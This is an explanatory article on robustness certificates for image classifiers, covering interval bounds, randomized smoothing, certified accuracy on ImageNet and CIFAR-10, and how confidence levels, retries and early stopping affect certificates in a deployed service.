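# Practical use of per-input robustness certificates in deployed AI systems

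## What a robustness certificate says about one input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to see or hear. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues soon after. Both groups fooled classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The inputs are usually pictures, but *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also describes a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" and a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting".

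In many defences, developers search for harmful alterations to inputs, train the model on what they find, and report how often a new search still succeeds. But a search can fail even when a harmful alteration exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten eight on which a strong attack, run for 200 steps with ten random restarts, could not change the network's answer. An exhaustive search then found an alteration within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

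A robustness certificate guarantees that no alteration of one input within a stated distance changes the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee replaces a search for such alterations. Do such certificates help in real applications when that distance is small? What must a deployer say and check about their scope, their confidence level and the software that issues them?

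### The definition

Write f(x) for the class that a model f assigns to an input x, where x is a list of numbers such as the colour values of an image. A certificate of radius r at x guarantees that

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

The inputs x′ that meet the condition make up the perturbation set. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If two values each move by 0.3, the change measures 0.3 in ℓ∞, about 0.42 in ℓ2 and 0.6 in ℓ1. A certificate of radius 0.35 would cover this change in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2, so a radius means little without its norm. Together, the norm and radius express a threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker can change and by how much.

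For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the largest valid radius is the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) lists this as an exact certificate. Neural networks rarely have such a formula. Their certified radius is normally a lower bound on the true robust distance, so a change just beyond it may leave the prediction the same.

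A verifier is software that tries to prove or refute such a guarantee. It is sound if every property it declares proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" for an input that is safe. Most verification work concerns networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying these networks exactly, as a complete verifier must, is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Practical verifiers first compute quick, incomplete bounds. If those fail, they split the problem into smaller cases, a technique called branch and bound.

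To describe a whole model, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a chosen radius. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They let every colour value change by up to 2/255, two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The network classified 79.21% of unaltered images correctly, and 68.39% under a standard battery of attacks. Its certified accuracy was 65.08%. The share of images on which the network is both correct and robust must therefore lie between 65.08% and 68.39%.

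The same bracket is nearly useless for this network's teacher, a model with the same architecture that was trained using attacks alone. The teacher withstood the attacks on 72.41% of images, but Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher may well be more robust than this network, so a missing certificate does not prove that an input is unsafe.

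The certificates discussed so far are deterministic. They are proofs about the model, provided the verifier has no faults. Statistical certificates come from random sampling. In randomized smoothing, the best-known method, a smoothed classifier returns the class that its base model most often gives when random noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with probability at least 1 − α their procedure either issues a valid certificate or abstains because the evidence does not support an answer. The user picks α, the maximum allowed probability that random sampling yields a false certificate for one input. A valid statistical certificate covers every change within its radius, just as a deterministic one does, so α is not an attacker's chance of success.

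### A radius computed by hand

Interval bound propagation is about the simplest way to obtain a deterministic certificate. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that leading methods for training certifiable networks still rely on it. The method sends a box of inputs through the network and records a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. For a layer that computes Wx + b, Gowal and colleagues track the centre μ of the box and its half-width s. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-width is |W|s, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to each end of the interval separately. The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

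Take a network with two inputs, at the point (0.6, 0.2), and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2).

The network's margin is m = h1 + h2 − 0.5. The network answers A when m is positive and B when m is negative. At the given point, h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.8, so m = 0.7 and the answer is A.

Now let each input move by up to ε, an ℓ∞ change. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 can then fall by 2ε. As long as ε is at most 0.2, the intervals give

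m ≥ (0.4 − 2ε) + (0.8 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 0.7 − 4ε.

This bound reaches zero at ε = 0.175, and that is the radius that intervals certify.

The true radius is 0.35. When both hidden units are active, x2 cancels out of their sum and m = 2x1 − 0.5, so the margin reaches zero only when x1 has dropped from 0.6 to 0.25. Switching a unit off does not bring the boundary closer, because h1 + h2 is never smaller than 2x1. The point (0.24, 0.2), slightly further out, is a counterexample, an input for which the property fails, because the margin there is −0.02 and the answer is B.

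The interval calculation loses half the radius because it combines the lowest values of h1 and h2, which no single input can produce. The lowest h1 requires x2 to rise, while the lowest h2 requires it to fall. At ε = 0.175, the calculation uses h1 = 0.05, which occurs at the corner (0.425, 0.375), and h2 = 0.45, which occurs at (0.425, 0.025), and gets a margin of zero. The actual margin at each of those corners is 0.35. An application that needed a radius of 0.2 would get no certificate from this method, although the network is robust well beyond that.

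This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the simplest example. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, even though x − x is always 0. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that this excess grows from layer to layer in a deep network because each layer starts from the inflated intervals of the one before.

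More careful bounding methods recover the loss but take more computation. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) express values inside the network as formulas in the inputs where they can. In their small example, plain intervals place the output between 0 and 22, while formulas place it between 6 and 16. Splitting the input range into pieces narrows their plain-interval bounds to between 2 and 20. In the network above, splitting the range of x2 at 0.2 and bounding each part separately raises the certified radius to about 0.233. Linear relaxations of the kind described in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) can use the lower bound ReLU(v) ≥ v, which here gives m ≥ 2x1 − 0.5 and certifies the full radius of 0.35.

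Another method uses the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which an output can change as the input changes. Dividing the margin m by that constant gives a certified radius. The constant is usually estimated by multiplying the constants of the separate layers, a shortcut that Brau and colleagues call overly pessimistic. In the example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and 0.7/4 is 0.175 again. The actual constant is 2, which gives a radius of 0.35.

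Training can close much of this gap, because a network can learn weights that suit the method. Gowal and colleagues found that training with interval bounds makes those loose bounds fairly tight. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit has a certified radius of about 0.24.

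### What the definition leaves out

The definition of a certificate doesn't depend on the correct answer, so if the model is wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the region. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Every input gets a certificate, but the accuracy is poor. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a valid certificate.

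The guarantee also does not cover unchecked inputs outside the certified regions. For example, certificates for ten thousand test photographs guarantee nothing about the next photograph from the camera unless it falls inside one of those regions.

A certificate for small ℓ2 changes will seldom cover a small rotation or shift of a picture, which can alter many pixel values by a large amount while a person still sees the same object. The certificate can also offer little protection when changes are measured in a different norm. Cullen and colleagues prove that an ℓ2 radius r on an input with d values protects against ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, at which Mangal and colleagues compare published results, covers an equal change to every value of only about 0.65 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The smallest change an ordinary image file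 can store is one step.

Mangal and colleagues know this objection and defend norms as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They doubt that anyone can define general similarity precisely enough for a proof, and if a second model judged which inputs are similar, an attacker could fool both models at once. This is a fair defence of norms as a starting point, but it does not show that a given radius matches what attackers of a given product can do. The deployer has to argue that separately.

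Finally, the definition covers only a single function from inputs to classes. It does not cover the camera, the software that acts on the answer, the people who read it, theft of the model, or backdoors planted during training. Mangal and colleagues describe the link between a robust model and a safe system as a relatively unexplored question.

### Certificates on test data and on live inputs

Before release, developers run the verifier on test data with known labels to obtain a certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over the whole population of inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that stays within the radius. The proof assumes that the correct label does not change within that radius and that inputs with different labels lie at least twice that radius apart.

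A test set gives an estimate of the population figure. For 10,000 independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the overestimate to about 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. This bound applies only if the images resemble the live ones and were not used to tune the model. Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning on the test set is common in this field. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the achievable combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy were worse in every comparison, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

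Even when reported correctly, certified accuracy is an average, so a deployer who knows that it is 65% does not know whether a new input belongs to that 65%.

To find out whether a live input has a certificate, the system has to run the verifier on it, and abstain or call in a person if no certificate results. Because the correct label is unknown at this point, the check can establish only that the prediction is stable. Suppose an attacker starts from an original input x and submits x′, at a distance of no more than r. If x′ has a certificate of radius r, then x lies inside the certified region and the model gives both inputs the same class, though that class may be wrong. If the attacker moved further than r, the certificate is still true but offers no protection. Mangal and colleagues warn that attackers can also exploit the check's failures to make the system less useful.

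Checking inputs during operation requires a fast method. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 networks from a single training method at radius 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A developer can perhaps spend that long once before release, but a vehicle cannot wait 1,000 seconds for each camera frame. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit avoid most of this computation, because the constant is known in advance and the margin comes with the prediction. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and computes certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, around 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates.

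## How large the certified region is for an ImageNet classifier

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to test whether a method works on realistic pictures. A classifier usually receives each photograph as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* in 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on pictures of this size. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, still describe it as a scalable standard for certifying classifiers.

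### From votes to a radius

The method scales colour values to lie between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. For a picture x, the software then takes these steps:

1. It runs the base model on about 100 noisy copies of x and notes the most common answer, A.
2. It runs the model on n new copies, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for A. Reusing the old copies would bias the count towards whichever class happened to win there.
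3. From the count it computes p, a lower bound on the probability that the model answers A on a noisy copy. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns A with the certified radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a bare majority gives no certified radius, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

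If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the answer A, then with α = 0.001 the lower bound p is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(p) is then 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.145.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because 100,000 samples cannot prove that p equals 1. With the same α, the most they can support is r = 3.8σ, which is 1.9 here. A larger radius needs more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. The base model also has to cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when developers train the base model on clean pictures alone.

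### Why the radius is valid

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the picture, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead of x. We know only that the base model classifies at least a share p of the copies around x as A. How small could A's share become around x + δ?

The answer comes from the most damaging base model that fits this fact. Such a model must answer A on some set of points that the noise around x hits with probability p. It does the most damage if the noise around x + δ rarely hits that set. The ratio between the two noise densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, rules out anything worse. This boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, so A's share around x + δ is at least

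Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

In the example, A keeps at least 90% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and at least 54% after a change of length 1.1, so the smoothed classifier still answers A in both cases. But near the edge of the region, a system that counts only a few hundred votes may be unable to tell that A has the majority. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to make the system abstain while staying within the certified radius.

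The proof assumes nothing about how the base model works, so the method can handle very large networks. It also means that the certificate depends only on one vote count. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from that count, because for any change longer than the radius, some base model with the same votes would give a different smoothed answer. For a linear model with two classes, the radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. At the other extreme, they construct a model with a one-dimensional input that answers B in an interval around x and A everywhere else. If the interval is narrow enough that A wins slightly more than half the votes at x, the certified radius is close to zero. Yet moving away from x only adds votes for A, so the smoothed answer is A at every distance.

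### What a radius of 1.145 covers

If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.145 evenly over all 150,528 values, each value moves by 1.145/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is three quarters of one grey level on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it cannot store this change. Changing every value by one level gives a length of 1.52, which is outside the region, but the attacker could change about 85,000 of the values by one level each and stay inside it.

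The same length allows larger changes when fewer colour values change, such as 29 levels in each of 100 values or 9 levels in each of 1,000. The certificate covers turning one white pixel yellow, which changes a single value over its full range and has length 1. It doesn't cover turning that pixel black, because this changes three values and has length 1.73.

The noise used in the vote is far larger than the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise pattern has length 0.5 × 388, or about 194, which is around 170 times the radius. Because the noise is random, its component along any one direction is only about σ, while an attacker can put the entire length of a change into the direction that does the most harm.

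### Certified accuracy since 2019

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) achieved larger gains on ImageNet in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier, instead of training a special classifier for noisy images. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. It cleans each noisy copy in one step, and the classifier labels the result. The two models together act as the base model, so the same theorem applies, and neither needs retraining. A single cleaning step worked better than the generator's usual sequence of many steps.

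The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. For each radius, the middle column gives the accuracy of the best classifier trained for smoothing among those that Carlini and colleagues compared.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best specially trained classifier, up to 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
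| 1.5 | 29 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

Each entry in a column uses the noise level that works best at its radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole column. The 2019 classifier with σ = 0.5 reaches 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 29% at 1.5, then falls to zero at 2.0 because 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius that large at this noise level. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 pictures and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000, so the sampling error is roughly three or four percentage points either way, and small differences between entries mean little.

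Using these certificates also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet pictures by itself. With noise and cleaning, its accuracy falls to 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and to 60.0% at σ = 1.

Later work has improved these figures, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one model to clean and label each picture in a single pass. They report ImageNet gains over the diffusion methods of 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a separate component to choose the noise level for each picture. The theorem still holds because that component is itself smoothed, which keeps the noise level constant near the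 picture. The gains on ImageNet are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Even if the largest gain from Lei and colleagues applied in full to the 29.5% at radius 2, most pictures would still lack a correct and certified answer at that radius.

Deterministic certificates, which don't need thousands of votes, have also reached ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit up to a billion parameters and evaluates them at ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1. The usual radius for such networks is 36/255, which is only about 0.14.

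Two other results from 2026 do not fit in the table. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists 41.1% for its method at radius 1.0. The column labels are probably wrong, because the paper also lists 36.8% at radius 0.5 for plain smoothing with σ = 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues measured 37% at radius 1.0 for that setting. The other entries in the row also match at twice the stated radius. As labelled, the new method scores well below the diffusion approach at radius 1.0. If the radii are doubled, it scores higher than everything in the table at radius 2.0.

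Lin and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They avoid the noisy runs by treating most of the network as linear near the picture and sampling from the resulting approximate distribution. Their confidence bound accounts for the sampling error but not the approximation error, so neither p nor the radius is a proven lower bound for the real smoothed classifier.

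Such shortcuts are attractive because certifying without them is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the full set of 50,000 pictures this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

On CIFAR-10, the 2019 method certified 61% of images at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues raised these figures to 79.3%, 65.5% and 35.5% after some extra training of the classifier, which had also learned from additional data. BRONet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, certifies 70.6% at 0.14 and 42.5% at 0.42 (*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, 2025).

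### The loss between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

An ℓ2 radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of input values. If no value changes by more than ε, the squared ℓ2 length of the change is a sum of d terms that are each at most ε², so the length is at most ε√d. A change that moves every value by exactly ε reaches this bound.

For ImageNet, √d is 388, so a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 3.04 to cover changes of up to two grey levels in every colour value. No method in the table certifies more than about 23% of pictures at a radius of 3.0. Covering eight levels, a common choice for attacks on CIFAR-10, would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that requires σ to be at least 3.2. Noise that strong, more than three times the full range of a colour value, would obscure most of the picture.

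A better analysis of the same votes cannot avoid this loss. Cohen and colleagues prove that if only the vote probabilities are known, Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball and nothing beyond it. This is because the votes at x cannot rule out a base model that relies on the average of all d values. If an attacker adds the same ε to every value, the average shifts by ε, while the noise in it is only σ/√d. Such a model could therefore change its answer once ε exceeded a small multiple of σ/√d.

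Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. For ℓ∞, however, the averaging argument applies to any noise that is independent from value to value and has a finite standard deviation σ, so another such distribution can improve the multiple but cannot remove the √d.

Higher resolution helps somewhat, because a large picture remains recognisable under more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which a smoothed classifier for small pictures is adapted to pictures with twice the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. The averaging halves the noise, so the new classifier can use twice the σ and certifies twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the guaranteed change per value stays the same. A larger ℓ2 radius on a larger picture therefore does not always give better protection.

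BRONet shows that a network with good ℓ2 certificates can still be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, only 21.0% of its answers survive ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by up to eight levels. A network trained for ℓ∞ certificates at that size has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 52.0%, compared with 81.6% for BRONet.

### The gap between certificates and attacks

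True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and *LiST* (2026) recommends using the two together. BRONet's results give both figures for changes of up to two levels per value, which on CIFAR-10 have an ℓ2 length of at most 111/255. Its certified accuracy is 42.5% at 108/255, so it is slightly lower at 111/255. Its accuracy under an actual attack with two-level changes is 68.8%, which leaves a gap of about 26 points. A network with certificates made for ℓ∞ has a gap of only three points for changes of the same size, with 62.7% certified accuracy and 65.9% accuracy under attack, so most of BRONet's gap probably comes from converting between norms.

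Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at distances beyond its certified radii and succeeded on some images, so the certificates for those images could not have been extended much further. The failures are weaker evidence of robustness, because the attack took only 20 steps and optimized a substitute for the attacker's real objective, and the researchers did not try to develop a strong attack.

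A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can come from a poor certificate, a poor attack or a mismatch between the two. All three problems affect *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which found a gap of up to 30 points. Each certificate used only 200 samples, the attacks were designed against a different model, and the attack limit was measured in ℓ∞ while the certificates were in ℓ2. The paper rightly calls the comparison a consistency check.

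### A camera that moves a hundredth of a millimetre

Norms are an awkward way to describe changes in a robot's camera images, which come mostly from the camera moving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for camera movement called MetaRoom. Its data come from dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, from which software can compute the picture a camera would take from any nearby position. The networks sort pictures of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. The task is to prove that the class stays the same when the camera moves slightly along one axis or turns slightly about another.

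The movements are tiny. The benchmark's examples are 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees. Turning a camera by that angle shifts its line of sight by about 0.02 millimetres at a distance of five metres. Any robot driving across a floor will shake its camera by far more.

The small size is partly due to how the benchmark describes the movement. For each colour value, the designers record the lowest and highest level it reaches during the movement, and the verifier must prove the property for every combination of levels between those limits. Nearly all of these combinations are pictures that no camera position could produce. Intervals lose information here just as they did inside the small network in the previous section.

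A camera movement along one axis, however, is described by a single number, so proofs for small movements can in principle be combined to cover a larger one. A proof for 0.01 millimetres in either direction covers a stretch of 0.02 millimetres, so 500 such proofs laid end to end would cover a centimetre. It isn't practical to divide a region in 150,528 dimensions this way. The same competition also includes an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, and its tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include it in the main track.

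### Whether such small regions are useful

Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level in each value of an ImageNet image has a typical length of 1.52, so it usually lies outside a radius of 1.145. Sensor noise is therefore a poor example of what small certificates cover, though their supporters often mention it. For a smoothed classifier, the vote is better evidence of tolerance to such noise. The copies already carry noise of about 127 levels, and one more level hardly changes their distribution, so a model that gives the same answer on 99% of them is very likely to tolerate sensor noise.

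Rounding is a better example because the software limits the size of the change and a deployer can check that limit. Two programs that decode or resize the same photograph may round its colour values differently. If each value moves by at most half a level, the total length of the change is at most 0.76, so a certificate of radius 1.145 proves that the smoothed answer will be the same. The results of Carlini and colleagues suggest that between 54% and 71% of ImageNet pictures can have a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.76.

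An attacker has no such limit. Someone who can alter a picture at all can usually change each value by more than three quarters of a grey level, and turning a single pixel from white to black already exceeds the certified radius in the example. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a deployer reliable information. That is too strong for cases like rounding, and they accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the radius. They are right about an attacker who can alter the picture freely, and eleven points of ordinary accuracy is a lot to lose for so little protection.

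Certificates can also help to compare models, but only some comparisons prove that one model is more robust. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack at the same radius, the first is more robust at that radius on the tested images, whatever attacks people invent later. Cohen and colleagues showed this for a smoothed network compared with an undefended one. Comparing two certified accuracies proves less, because the model with the lower figure may be just as robust but harder to certify. The ranking can also change with the radius, as it does between 1.0 and 3.0 in the table.

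Cullen and colleagues say radii might help rank inputs by risk, but they consider this a rule of thumb without theoretical support. Radii are more dependable as a regression test, which developers repeat after every change to a model. Certifying a fixed set of 500 ImageNet pictures at 110 seconds each takes about 15 GPU-hours, which is practical for each release. If the radii shrink after retraining, the base model has become less consistent under noise around those pictures, even if its accuracy on the test set is unchanged. A lost certificate is harder to interpret with a deterministic verifier, because the network may be as stable as before and only the bounds looser. Developers then have to search for a counterexample or give the verifier more time.

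## What the confidence level means over a million queries

Suppose a service runs a smoothed classifier on a million images a day. It takes 100,000 votes per image and sets α to 0.001, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes as standard practice. Each certificate then has a confidence level of 99.9%.

### What α limits

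α limits the probability that random noise misleads the procedure on one given image. The image is fixed and only the noise varies. If the service certified the same image many times with new noise, on average at most one run in a thousand would issue a false certificate.

α gives no information about the share of images that are safe. A classifier that abstains on every image satisfies α = 0.001, and so does one that certifies a wrong answer for every image.

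α is also not the probability that an issued certificate is false. Suppose that 990,000 of the day's images lie exactly on the smoothed classifier's decision boundary, where any certificate would be false, and that the other 10,000 all get valid certificates. The procedure may then issue 990 false certificates, or 9% of all those issued. This would not happen on an ordinary day, but an attacker could submit such images.

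At a million images a day, the expected number of false certificates is at most 1,000 a day. The real number is probably much lower. A certificate can be true even when the estimate behind it is too high, because the smoothed classifier is often robust beyond the radius that the theorem guarantees. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the usual lower bound on the vote share, is also conservative. Voráček points out that this bound can never be too high if the true share exceeds α^(1/n), where n is the number of votes. Here that threshold is 99.993%.

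When sampling is done properly, the errors in false certificates are also usually small. For example, if the true share is 90%, the correct radius is 1.28σ, and an unlucky sample that pushes the bound too high overstates the radius by only about 0.0015σ on average.

### Correcting for many queries

A deployer may still want a guarantee that covers all of a day's certificates together. The probability of at least one false certificate among N images is at most N × α. To keep it below 0.001 for a million images, the service must set α to 10⁻⁹. For a whole year at the same level, α must be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². This correction works even if an attacker chooses each image after seeing the earlier answers, as long as the service draws new noise for each image and the attacker cannot predict it.

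The correction reduces the radius only slightly when there are many votes. If the true share is p, all n votes agree with probability pⁿ. A unanimous vote therefore rules out only values of p with pⁿ below α, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n) and the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this radius as a multiple of σ.

| Votes per image | α = 0.001 | α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
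| 100 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.87 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.53 |

The picture from the previous section, with 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.5, had a certified radius of 1.145 at α = 0.001. At α = 10⁻⁹ the radius is still about 1.128, so a deployer has little reason to keep α at 0.001 for a large service. Reducing the number of votes shrinks the radius more. With 990 votes out of 1,000 and α = 0.001, the radius is about 0.99, although this takes only a hundredth of the computation.

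### Trying again and stopping early

The guarantee assumes that the service fixes the number of votes in advance and runs the test once. If the service instead retries with new noise whenever it fails to get a certificate, each attempt on an image at the decision boundary can have a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. The chance of at least one false certificate is then about 1% after ten attempts and about 63% after a thousand. An attacker can get the same effect by submitting an image repeatedly, perhaps changing one pixel each time to avoid a check for duplicates. The correction for many queries covers this only if every attempt counts as a query.

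Stopping early causes the same problem in a less obvious way. If the software recalculates the 99.9% bound after every vote and issues a certificate as soon as the bound passes one half, each calculation is another chance to issue a false certificate. The bound's margin for random error shrinks slightly faster than the largest random swings in the vote share, so with no limit on the number of votes, the software would eventually certify an image on the boundary with probability 1.

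Fixing the number of votes at 100,000 is wasteful, however. Voráček notes that ten votes may be enough to see that an image will not get a certificate, which makes the other 99,990 unnecessary. For another image 100,000 votes may be too few, but the service cannot run a second test because the first has used up all of α.

Confidence sequences solve both problems. A confidence sequence gives a new bound as votes arrive, and all of its bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α. The software can therefore stop collecting votes at any time. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

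The simpler way is to check the votes only when their number reaches 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to divide α among the checks. The first check may fail with probability α/2, the second with α/6, the third with α/12, and the kth with α/(k(k + 1)). The total never exceeds α, however long the sampling lasts. The sixteenth check, at 65,536 votes, may fail with probability α/272, and the table above suggests that such a reduction makes little difference at that number of votes.

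The other way uses an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if p had that value. In a fair game, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. With α = 0.001, the software can therefore discard a value of p once the gambler betting against it has 1,000 units.

In Voráček's tests on CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 531 votes on average to decide whether an image could get a certificate of radius 0.5, and 2,130 votes for radius 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes and gives each a quarter of α, needed 1,976 and 4,623 votes for the same radii. These savings depend on asking a yes-or-no question about a radius chosen in advance. To estimate the vote share to within 0.01, the betting method needed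 almost 200,000 votes.

Combining methods can easily make the stated failure probability too low. *RRISE*, the 2026 paper that estimated the cost of certifying ImageNet, compares its method with one that checks the votes up to ten times and stops when more votes seem unlikely to change the radius. That method then uses the ordinary bound for a fixed number of votes, so its real failure probability could be up to ten times the stated one.

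### The cost per image

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. At that speed, a service that handles a million pictures a day would need about 1,270 graphics processors. Lin and colleagues timed ordinary smoothing at 123.5 seconds per picture and the betting method at 24.9 seconds, with nearly the same certified accuracy. With the betting method, the service would still need almost 290 processors. Taking 1,000 votes instead of 100,000 would reduce the 1,270 processors to about 13, but the radii would be smaller.

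Two methods from 2026 avoid taking votes on live images almost entirely. Each replaces part of the guarantee with a new assumption.

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one pass. The surrogate is trained on the results of up to 10,000 noisy runs on each training image. Because it can overestimate the shares, the developers compare its predictions with real votes on separate calibration images. They choose an offset large enough that, once it is subtracted, the prediction is too high on only a small fraction of those images. For a live image, the software subtracts the offset from the predicted share and calculates the radius from the result.

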